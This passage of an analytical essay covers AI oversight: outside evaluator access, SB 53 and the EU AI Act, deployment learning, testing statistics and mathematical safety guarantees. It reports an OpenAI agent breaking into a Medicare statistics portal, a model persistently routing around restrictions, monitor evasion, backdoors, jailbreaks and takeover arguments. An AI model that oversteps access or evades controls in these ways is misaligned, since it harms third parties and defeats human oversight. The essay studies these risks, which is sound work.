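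Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen four assessors: Apollo; METR; Transluce, which studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

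Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read their raw reasoning. They can also study some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and the documents that make up its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It supplies the computing power but pays Transluce nothing. Transluce controls the text of its report and may reveal which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

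However, Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public report will leave out the models that matter most. But the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company will read them.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and check whether anyone could detect such intentions from a model's reasoning. Apollo may also explain publicly what limited its work.

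NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. The weakness of both companies' arrangements is that they are voluntary, so either company can decline to invite its evaluators back.

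### What the law can compel

California has turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of risks from using its models internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

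The company still writes the framework, including its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not require the company to admit an outside evaluator, and it gives California no power to stop a release. The act prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would probably fall under that exception.

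The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine developers for giving false information or refusing access.

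European and American developers still make the first assessment themselves. A code of practice that they can follow to show compliance with the AI Act asks them to define how much risk they will accept. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable whether the Commission may examine a model that only the developer's staff use. SB 53 does require a summary in that case, but the developer writes it.

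### Amodei's proposals

Amodei wants the US Congress to go further than California has. Stanton lists the five principles he proposed on 30 November:

1. Developers must assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
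3. Developers must give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help develop its successors.
5. The law must moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

The second principle would make the biggest change, because it takes the final decision away from the developer. Amodei adds that these decisions should follow a defined administrative process, so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. The first and third principles would give outsiders more evidence, including about unreleased models. The last two would limit the pace no matter how safe a developer believed its models were.

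*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. A month earlier, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill because it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than nothing. Amodei's later position is much better on this point, but a company that helps draft the rules for its industry has the same conflict of interest as one that writes its own policy.

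A deeper objection is that these systems may be dangerous however carefully a company behaves. Amodei holds that the risks depend on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices can make those risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. The dispute is about far more capable systems. If nobody knows how to control such a system, a developer could follow every procedure and still fail.

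Neither side can settle this yet, because the systems do not exist, but the dispute affects what a regulator should ask. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its procedures will miss the possibility that the procedures cannot work. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment. Under his second principle, a government could also block a model from a developer that had done everything asked of it. The government would still need tests that reveal the danger, and Anthropic often found that it lacked such tests.

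### Has outside review changed any decisions?

A review corrects a company's judgment only if it changes what the company does. Otherwise it just records that judgment, though voters, courts and investors may find the record useful.

So far, there is better evidence that outside evaluators influence what developers put on record than that they influence what developers train or release. After METR criticised the February report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public text, but Opus 4.6 was already on sale and METR agreed that the model posed little risk. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, five days after METR had called this plausible. METR's review may have prompted the announcement, but so may Anthropic's duties to investors. No public evidence shows that an outside evaluator has made either company cancel a training run or withhold a model.

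Developers could make the effect of a review easier to see by giving the evaluators their own written risk estimate and plans before reading it. If reviews correct much, some of these plans should change afterwards, including some that are expensive to change, and not just the wording of reports. A case in which the evaluators reject the company's conclusion would be especially informative, since METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk from automated research both times.

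Comparing two separate reviews can also give an estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose two teams examine the same risk assessment. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 errors appear on both lists. The second team therefore found half of the first team's errors. If it finds errors in general at that rate, its 10 are about half of the total, so there are about 20. The teams have found 16 between them and missed about 4. This works only if the teams work independently. If both read the same selected documents, they will tend to find the same errors, and the estimate will be too low. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point about the METR team at Anthropic, saying that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

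Even a perfect review is useful to a decision only if it arrives before the decision is made. METR's judgment on the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, 113 days later, and within days Anthropic published its assessment of a newer model. Embedded evaluators could shorten this delay considerably if they see the evidence at the same time as the company's staff and can raise concerns before writing a report.

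## Is human judgment fast and reliable enough?

Even an evaluator with no financial interest in the answer needs time to find it and may get it wrong. Continual judgment works only if people can notice a fault, understand it and correct it before the harm becomes permanent. AI developers who favour this approach think the best way to get good at it is to release models gradually and learn from how people use them.

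### The case for learning from use

In its statement on safety, OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, developers could learn little from today's models about the one that matters, and their best practice for it would be to treat each model as more dangerous than it looks. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

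Users try things that no test designer has thought of, and some try to break the system. The developer therefore finds faults while the models are still weak enough that most errors can be repaired. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, quoted in Willison (2023), suggested making the steps even smaller by releasing successive snapshots from a single training run instead of waiting for a major upgrade. Each new model would then differ only slightly from one that people had already studied.

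In 2026, OpenAI paused a model built for long tasks after use revealed failures that testing had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction. OpenAI found that the new one often kept looking for a way around it, sometimes through a series of steps that each seemed acceptable. Nobody had written a test for this because no earlier model had been so persistent. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole series of steps and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. A replay is an imperfect check because the model does not do the same thing every time, but OpenAI did find and repair a fault that its staff had not foreseen.

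Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detecting dangerous use matters more than preventing it. An attacker who faces only a model's refusals can keep trying and needs to succeed once. An attacker who faces a monitor has to escape notice every time. Suppose a model wrongly answers 5 percent of dangerous requests. After 50 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of getting an answer is

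1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If instead a monitor notices only 5 percent of such requests, the same calculation gives a 92 percent chance of catching the attacker within 50 attempts. Detection also burdens honest users less. If nine in ten people who ask a certain question about biology have good reasons, refusing everyone would mostly turn away legitimate users, whereas flagging the question mainly takes up investigators' time. But an attacker who gets what they want on the second attempt will probably not be caught, and flagging helps only if someone acts on it.

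Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so Brundage saw this as an early case of gradual release and thought the caution had been reasonable. He also worried that the new statement would make OpenAI more inclined to release models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. This worry is fair, because a developer can accept the case for learning from use and still not know when to stop.

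### Faster models

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

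Reviewers who work at the same speed as before will therefore fall further behind. METR published its judgment on Anthropic's mid-July models after 113 days. In that time, a developer working at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in about 226 days.

The change may be much larger for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons from the public results of METR's study. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. If computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, as in the earlier example, two years' progress in one is an 81-fold gain. If computation still only triples, efficiency has to improve by a factor of

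81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3,

which is three normal years of research in one. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace without extra computing power would take nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

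The model is crude, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. But if AI now lets a researcher do ten days' work in one, a supervisor has a tenth of the time for each piece of work, unless AI speeds up supervision as much as research.

### The Medicare breach

Institutions can be slow even when nothing requires quick thinking. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, as instructed. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of another, Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the documents that the government tabled in parliament, which show how long people took to respond.

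| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

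OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then took about four weeks to tell the agency, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Once the agency's staff saw the message, they confirmed the weakness within four days, including a weekend. Most of the delay therefore occurred because no monitor raised an alarm at the time and OpenAI didn't treat reporting as urgent. A 15-day deadline, like California's for critical safety incidents, would have roughly halved the time between OpenAI recording the breach and emailing the agency.

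The consequences were mild. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, who called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised stronger safeguards. In Wiener's comparison of two times, people took almost three months to respond, and they could still correct the problem only because the agent had done nothing irreparable. If it had destroyed the agency's only copy of some records, the email in September would have come too late to save them.

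### Slower development and faster oversight

If human judgment is too slow for the technology, people can slow the technology down. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones will "give human researchers more time to study a new model". Two weeks is short compared with the 54 days before OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach, or the 113 days before METR's published review. Even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would not have been enough for METR. A waiting period will help much more if evaluators get access on the first day and already know what to look for.

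Altman and Brockman, whose proposal Reece also quotes, would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and relax the limit as confidence in safety methods grows. This addresses the risk that people might study a system for years and still not understand it. But the limit requires a way to measure the gap between people and AI, and AI systems are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

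Competitors also have to keep to any slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He did so in the middle of the study in which METR found that his own company had sped up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he expects that a slowdown of this length would need an international agreement.

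The other reply is to let AI do much of the monitoring. OpenAI has found that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's work, and a monitoring program can read every step an agent takes, at any hour. Barak suggests that developers always devote a fixed, high share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and safeguards, so that oversight grows with the systems it covers. He thinks monitoring may eventually need more computing power than the work it monitors.

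A monitor also has to be capable enough to understand what it reads. In an experiment described in METR's February progress report (2026), one model looked for signs that another was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. The monitor's success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. Developers who build a stronger model therefore have to choose between an older monitor that they know well but that may miss what the new model does, and a monitor built from the new model that may share its faults.

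People still have to deal with the alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day, and at five minutes each they would keep ten people busy full-time. The company can raise the threshold for an alarm, but the monitor will then miss more real faults.

### What a clean test record can show

Faster tests would not remove a statistical limit on what testing can establish. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

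(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing *n* trials without a failure would be less than 5 percent. Testers who see no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/*n*. For example, a million miles without an intervention rule out only a rate above about three per million miles. A single failure in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

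This is good enough for ordinary faults. A developer that runs 3,000 trials without seeing a fault can say that it occurs in at most one case in a thousand, and many products are less reliable than that. But at a rate of one in a thousand, a model used a billion times for the same task would fail a million times. That would be tolerable for clumsy summaries but not for instructions that help someone make a weapon.

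In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out what the limit means for software that keeps aircraft in the air. Designers of such systems often aimed for no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

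Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improving trend. This saves little time, because the remaining faults appear so rarely that observing the end of the trend takes about as long as testing the finished system. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote, as von Neumann proposed for vacuum tubes. This works only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Proving that such coincidences are rare enough would again take impossibly long testing. Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish reliability at this level.

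AI models make the problem harder. The rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future use, but attackers look for the rare inputs that cause failures. It also assumes that the system stays the same, so a developer that retrains a model should, strictly speaking, start counting again. Developers also train models against the faults they observe, which can remove the visible signs but not the cause. Models may also behave differently during testing.

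Supporters of gradual release can rightly argue that it provides far more evidence than laboratory testing. A laboratory might run a few thousand trials of a given task, while users may provide a billion. If none of those billion uses leads to a particular kind of failure, the rate of that failure is probably below three in a billion, which is about as strong as statistical evidence gets. However, this evidence cannot justify the initial release because it arrives only after people have taken the risk. It also includes only the failures that somebody notices, and a new model may replace the old one before enough evidence accumulates.

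OpenAI also stacks several safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before anyone was harmed. If a model fails once in a thousand uses and a monitor misses one failure in a thousand, harm occurs once in a million uses. Testers can check each rate separately with a few thousand trials. But they can multiply the rates only if the monitor catches the model's failures at least as well in use as in tests, and Butler and Finelli's objection applies to that assumption too.

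### Errors that allow no second try

Even very reliable judgment produces some errors if people use it often enough. This was the weakness in von Neumann's long sequence of small decisions: if each of 1,000 independent decisions is right with probability 0.999, the chance that all are right is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. On average one of the thousand will be wrong. How much this matters depends on whether people can repair the error. Let *e* be the chance that a decision is wrong and *r* the chance that people repair a wrong decision before it does lasting damage. The chance of getting through *n* decisions without lasting damage is then

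(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand and 1,000 decisions, the formula gives these results.

| Share of errors that people repair | Chance of no lasting damage |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 90 percent | 90% |
| 99 percent | 99% |

An institution that is good at repairing its errors can therefore be rather careless. One that gets 1 percent of its decisions wrong but repairs 99 percent of its errors also has a 90 percent chance of avoiding lasting damage, far better than a careful institution that can't repair any. This is the best argument for continual judgment, and it explains why Lindblom could defend officials who muddle through.

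But the number of decisions keeps growing. If people repair 90 percent of their errors, the chance of avoiding lasting damage still falls back to 37 percent after 10,000 decisions. Over a very long period, the institution has to keep improving so that its remaining risks add up to a small total. For example, a yearly risk that starts at 1 percent and halves every year never adds up to more than 2 percent.

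A few decisions may also matter much more than the rest. Suppose 999 decisions have the low error rate above and people repair 99 percent of the mistakes, but one more decision has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and a mistake there can't be repaired. The chance of avoiding lasting damage falls from 99 percent to 89 percent, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from that one decision. Practice on the other 999 reduces that risk only if they resemble the decision that can't be repaired.

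Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks that building an AI more powerful than humanity is a decision of this kind. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that developers can watch AI systems fail and try again only while the systems are too weak to overpower people. Once a system is strong enough to overpower everyone, a serious failure in its goals would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Methods developed on weaker systems therefore have to work the first time they are used on a system with that power.

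*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* criticises the book for discussing accidents in reactors and spacecraft without mentioning the many reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where the rewards grow with each rung but the top rung, wherever it is, will explode and kill everyone. According to the critique, experience with AI so far does not suggest that AI development works this way. If abilities grow gradually, people should see failures of increasing size well before a fatal one. They might ignore those warnings, but they would then have wasted many tries.

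A commenter on that post argues that gradual change does not remove the problem. However slowly people proceed, at some point they pass from failures they can learn from to ones where "failure kills the observer", and they must then rely on what they learned earlier. This is logically correct, but it does not show that the earlier knowledge will no longer apply. Engineers often test a design in conditions where failure is tolerable before relying on it where failure would be disastrous. They succeed when the two sets of conditions are similar in the ways that affect whether the design works.

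OpenAI's experience with its long-running model gives each side some support. The model's persistence exposed a fault that earlier models had hardly shown, so their record was a poor guide. But the company noticed the fault during limited use, paused the model, and restored access within weeks. This was possible because the model could not prevent anyone from pausing it, and Yudkowsky's argument implies that a much stronger system might be able to.

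Barak also disputes the assumption that one misaligned system could overpower everyone. He argues that the harm such a system can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today other countries contain it. If most advanced AI systems work for people who want to keep the peace, they could similarly contain the few that do not. This would make many otherwise fatal errors repairable, but it also requires that the defending systems do not share the fault. Copies of one model, or models trained in similar ways, might well share it.

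It is also uncertain how soon the question will become practical. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026, sees a meaningful risk that rapid progress will lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he guesses that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. Nobody can verify this forecast in advance, but it comes from someone who joined the board to oversee these decisions.

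### Where judgment is enough

Human judgment is fast and reliable enough when faults become visible before they do lasting harm, new situations resemble past ones, and someone is able and willing to stop the system. A shop's AI system for handling refunds can easily meet these conditions. The owner can cap each refund at £50, read the log every evening and switch the system off. A fault might cost a few thousand pounds, and next month's faults would look much like today's.

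An agent with internet access meets the conditions only if its developer restricts what it can reach, monitors it live and reports breaches promptly. In June 2026, OpenAI had not done enough of this. The conditions are much harder to meet for AI systems that do most of the work of building their successors, because a fault may pass into the next model before anyone notices it. The next model may also be able to do things that no earlier one could, including hiding the fault.

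Developers can partly answer this question by running drills. They can plant harmless faults in a system at random times, without warning the staff who watch it, and record how many the staff catch and how quickly. The 3/n rule applies here too. If the staff catch all of 300 planted faults in time, the developer can be 95 percent confident that they would miss at most 1 percent of similar faults. To show with the same confidence that the staff would miss at most one in a million, the developer would have to plant three million faults, and the staff would have to catch them all in time.

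## How would a mathematical guarantee about an AI system work?

Drills would need three million planted faults to support a failure rate of one in a million. A proof can support the same figure without any trials because it derives the figure from a description of the system and its surroundings. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that the makers of dangerous AI systems should supply such proofs, and they named the family of methods for producing them "guaranteed safe AI". They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a specification and a verifier.

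The specification has to state how much risk society accepts. The verifier has to show quantitatively that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and where its builders are unsure, it should allow for too many possible effects rather than too few.

### World model, specification and verifier

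The definition also has a version in symbols. A system follows a policy π, which picks each action on the basis of everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model *m* takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns the probabilities of what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a power grid keeps ten minutes of reserve all year. The verifier calculates this score or narrows it down to a range. If people accept one failure in a million, the verifier has to establish that

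ψ(π, m) ≥ 0.999999.

Without a world model, people can prove things only about a system's outputs, for example that a grid controller never orders a battery to discharge above its rated power. They need a world model to prove anything about the effects of those outputs, such as whether the lights stay on.

When nobody can give an event a sensible probability, the model may return a set of possible probabilities. Human behaviour is the main case. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to inspect, and suggest that the model could instead list the things a person might do. The makers of a household robot would then have to prove that it is safe whether or not a child runs into the kitchen, rather than predict whether one will.

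Specifications are hard to write when they depend on words like "harm". Under one definition in the 2024 paper, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug has harmed a patient who does worse than the default and would have done better on the right drug. But somebody has to choose the default. If it is the average recovery, a doctor who slows the recovery of an unusually healthy patient may not count as having done harm. A whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can state how far a car must stay from one.

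The paper grades different versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers.

| Part | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that AI may help to write and experts audit | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics, or a proof that holds in every possible world |
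| Specification | None, people's impressions, or plain language that an AI interprets | Handwritten rules for a few properties, or logical rules with some terms that a neural network interprets | Handwritten rules for safety as a whole, or a full statement of everything people want |
| Verifier | No tests, improvised tests or standard tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran for ever | A proven limit on the probability of failure, ideally with a proof short enough for people to read |

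Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need one of the top three grades of verifier. But their definition of "guaranteed" also includes estimates that would converge on the right answer given unlimited computing power. Such an estimate may be badly wrong when someone relies on it, so the definition covers some rather weak assurances.

Even the strongest guarantees will often only limit the probability of failure, because some dangers can occur whatever the system does. Lightning could bring down two power lines at once, for example, so nobody can prove that a power grid will never fail. Engineers can try to prove that it will fail less than once in a thousand years.

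### A limit of one in a million

Suppose a machine starts ten degrees below the temperature at which it breaks. At each step, the gap shrinks by one degree with probability 0.2 or grows by one degree with probability 0.8. No proof can show that the machine will never break, since the gap could shrink ten times in a row. But one can calculate the probability that it ever breaks, however long it runs.

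The method uses a certificate function, *V*, which must assign a non-negative number to every possible gap and equal 1 at the limit. From any other gap, the expected value of *V* after the next step must be no higher than its current value. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses nearly the same conditions for safety in general. The expected value must not rise outside the unsafe states, and the value must be at least 1 inside them.

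A natural guess is V(k) = rᵏ, where *k* is the gap and *r* is a number still to be found. After one step, the expected value is

0.2 × rᵏ⁻¹ + 0.8 × rᵏ⁺¹.

Setting this equal to rᵏ and dividing by rᵏ⁻¹ gives

r = 0.2 + 0.8r²,

which has the solutions r = 1 and r = 1/4. The first makes *V* equal to 1 everywhere and is no use. The second gives V(k) = (1/4)ᵏ, which is 1 when the gap is zero and gets smaller as the gap grows.

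Now imagine all the possible histories of the machine, and let each one stop if it reaches the limit. Since *V* does not rise on average at any step, its average over all the histories never exceeds its starting value, (1/4)¹⁰. Histories that have reached the limit have a value of 1, and the rest have a value of at least 0. The average is therefore at least as large as the probability of having reached the limit, and that probability can be no more than

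V(10) = (0.2/0.8)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or slightly less than one in a million. This holds after any number of steps, so it holds for ever. In this example the limit is also the exact answer, because in the histories that never reach danger the gap keeps growing and *V* falls towards zero.

Real systems have many variables, so a good certificate may be hard to guess. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses neural networks as the certificate functions. The answer is still the function's value at the start divided by the lowest value that counts as dangerous. A verifier has to confirm the conditions for every state in the model, but this check does not depend on how the function was found. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of specifications, any system with finitely many states has a certificate of this general type that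 gives the exact probability of meeting the specification.

### The same proof with a wrong number

Suppose the engineers were mistaken and the gap actually shrinks with probability 0.3. The same calculation gives r = 3/7, so the chance of ever reaching the limit is (3/7)¹⁰, or about 2 in 10,000, which is about 219 times the figure they proved.

| Chance that the gap shrinks at each step | Chance of ever reaching the limit |
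|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 1 in a million |
| 0.3 | About 2 in 10,000 |
| 0.4 | About 1.7 percent |
| 0.5 | Certain |

The last row needs a separate argument, because at 0.5 the only solution is r = 1. The average gap stays at 10 from step to step. Suppose the machine stops when the gap reaches either zero or some large number *N*, and let *h* be the chance that it reaches *N* first. The average gap at the end is N × h, which must still be 10, so h = 10/N. If *N* is a million, *h* is one in 100,000. As *N* grows, *h* approaches zero, so the machine is certain to reach the limit eventually. It does so within 100 steps in about 32 percent of cases.

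The original proof was valid, but it assumed that the gap shrinks with probability 0.2, when the true probability was 0.3. The checker could not detect this error because it can use only the model it is given. With the true figure, it would have rejected the certificate, because *V* would rise by an average of 37.5 percent at each step.

This mistake would be easy to make. Say the engineers watched the machine for 50 steps, saw the gap shrink in 10 of them and estimated the probability as 0.2. If the true probability were 0.3, they would still see it shrink in 10 or fewer steps about 8 percent of the time, so their data are consistent with both a risk of one in a million and a risk 219 times as high.

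The engineers can protect themselves by proving the result for a range of probabilities. The certificate (3/7)ᵏ never rises on average for any probability up to 0.3, even if the probability changes from step to step. Across that whole range, the chance of reaching the limit is at most 2 in 10,000. To get back to one in a million, the machine would have to start 17 steps from the limit instead of 10. A world model can allow for too much rather than too little in this way, but the machine must then run cooler than it probably needs to. The wider model could still be wrong in a way the engineers have not considered. For example, the proof gives no protection if a broken fan can raise the temperature by ten degrees in one step.

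This example gets the highest grade on the scale for verifiers because the proof is short enough for anyone to check by hand. So a guarantee can have the best possible verifier and still be off by a factor of hundreds.

### The case for demanding a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in the most dangerous systems, partly for reasons other than the number of trials. Someone could plant a backdoor that makes a model misbehave on a secret trigger, and finding it could be as hard as breaking a good cipher. Careful tests also miss ordinary weaknesses. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

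Some proponents of mathematical guarantees draw a historical comparison with bridges. According to the figures they cite, about 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. If these figures are right, bridges became at least 60 times safer. The comparison supports the idea that engineers should understand why a structure stands up, not just load it until they feel confident. But builders also replaced iron with better steel, and the United States began regular national inspections, a form of continual judgment, after the Silver Bridge collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people. Bridge designers also rely on calculations with generous safety margins, which are less rigorous than machine-checked proofs.

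The economic argument is stronger. A developer has to repeat thorough tests for every new system, which tempts it to test less carefully. Specifications and verification tools are expensive to create, but developers could reuse them, so each further guarantee would cost less. Proof certificates might also help rivals make agreements, since neither side would have to trust the other. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that several nuclear treaties succeeded partly because each side could check what the other was doing.

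They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out elaborate plans, which requires predicting the world well. So if AI becomes that dangerous, sufficiently good models must be possible. The argument is clever but incomplete, because a dangerous system needs to predict only the results of its own plan and may do so in a way that nobody can inspect. A guarantee needs a model that people can audit and that covers every action the system might propose.

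### The gatekeeper

In the design that Dalrymple took to the UK research agency ARIA, a "gatekeeper" would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular use, such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials (ARIA, 2024). People would first write the world model and the specification, with help from AI. Instead of acting on the world directly, a powerful AI system would then propose a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof. The plan would go ahead only if the proof passed. Otherwise, a simpler backup system would stay in charge.

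Checks on single actions can produce a guarantee about the whole future. Suppose an AI system runs the machine that starts ten steps from danger, and its actions affect the probability that the gap will shrink. The gatekeeper accepts an action only with a proof that this probability is at most 0.2. Then *V* never rises on average, and the chance of ever reaching the limit stays below one in a million, even if the AI system is incompetent or hostile. But there must always be a backup action that also keeps the probability at 0.2 or less. Rejecting the AI system's proposals can't protect a grid that has no safe action left.

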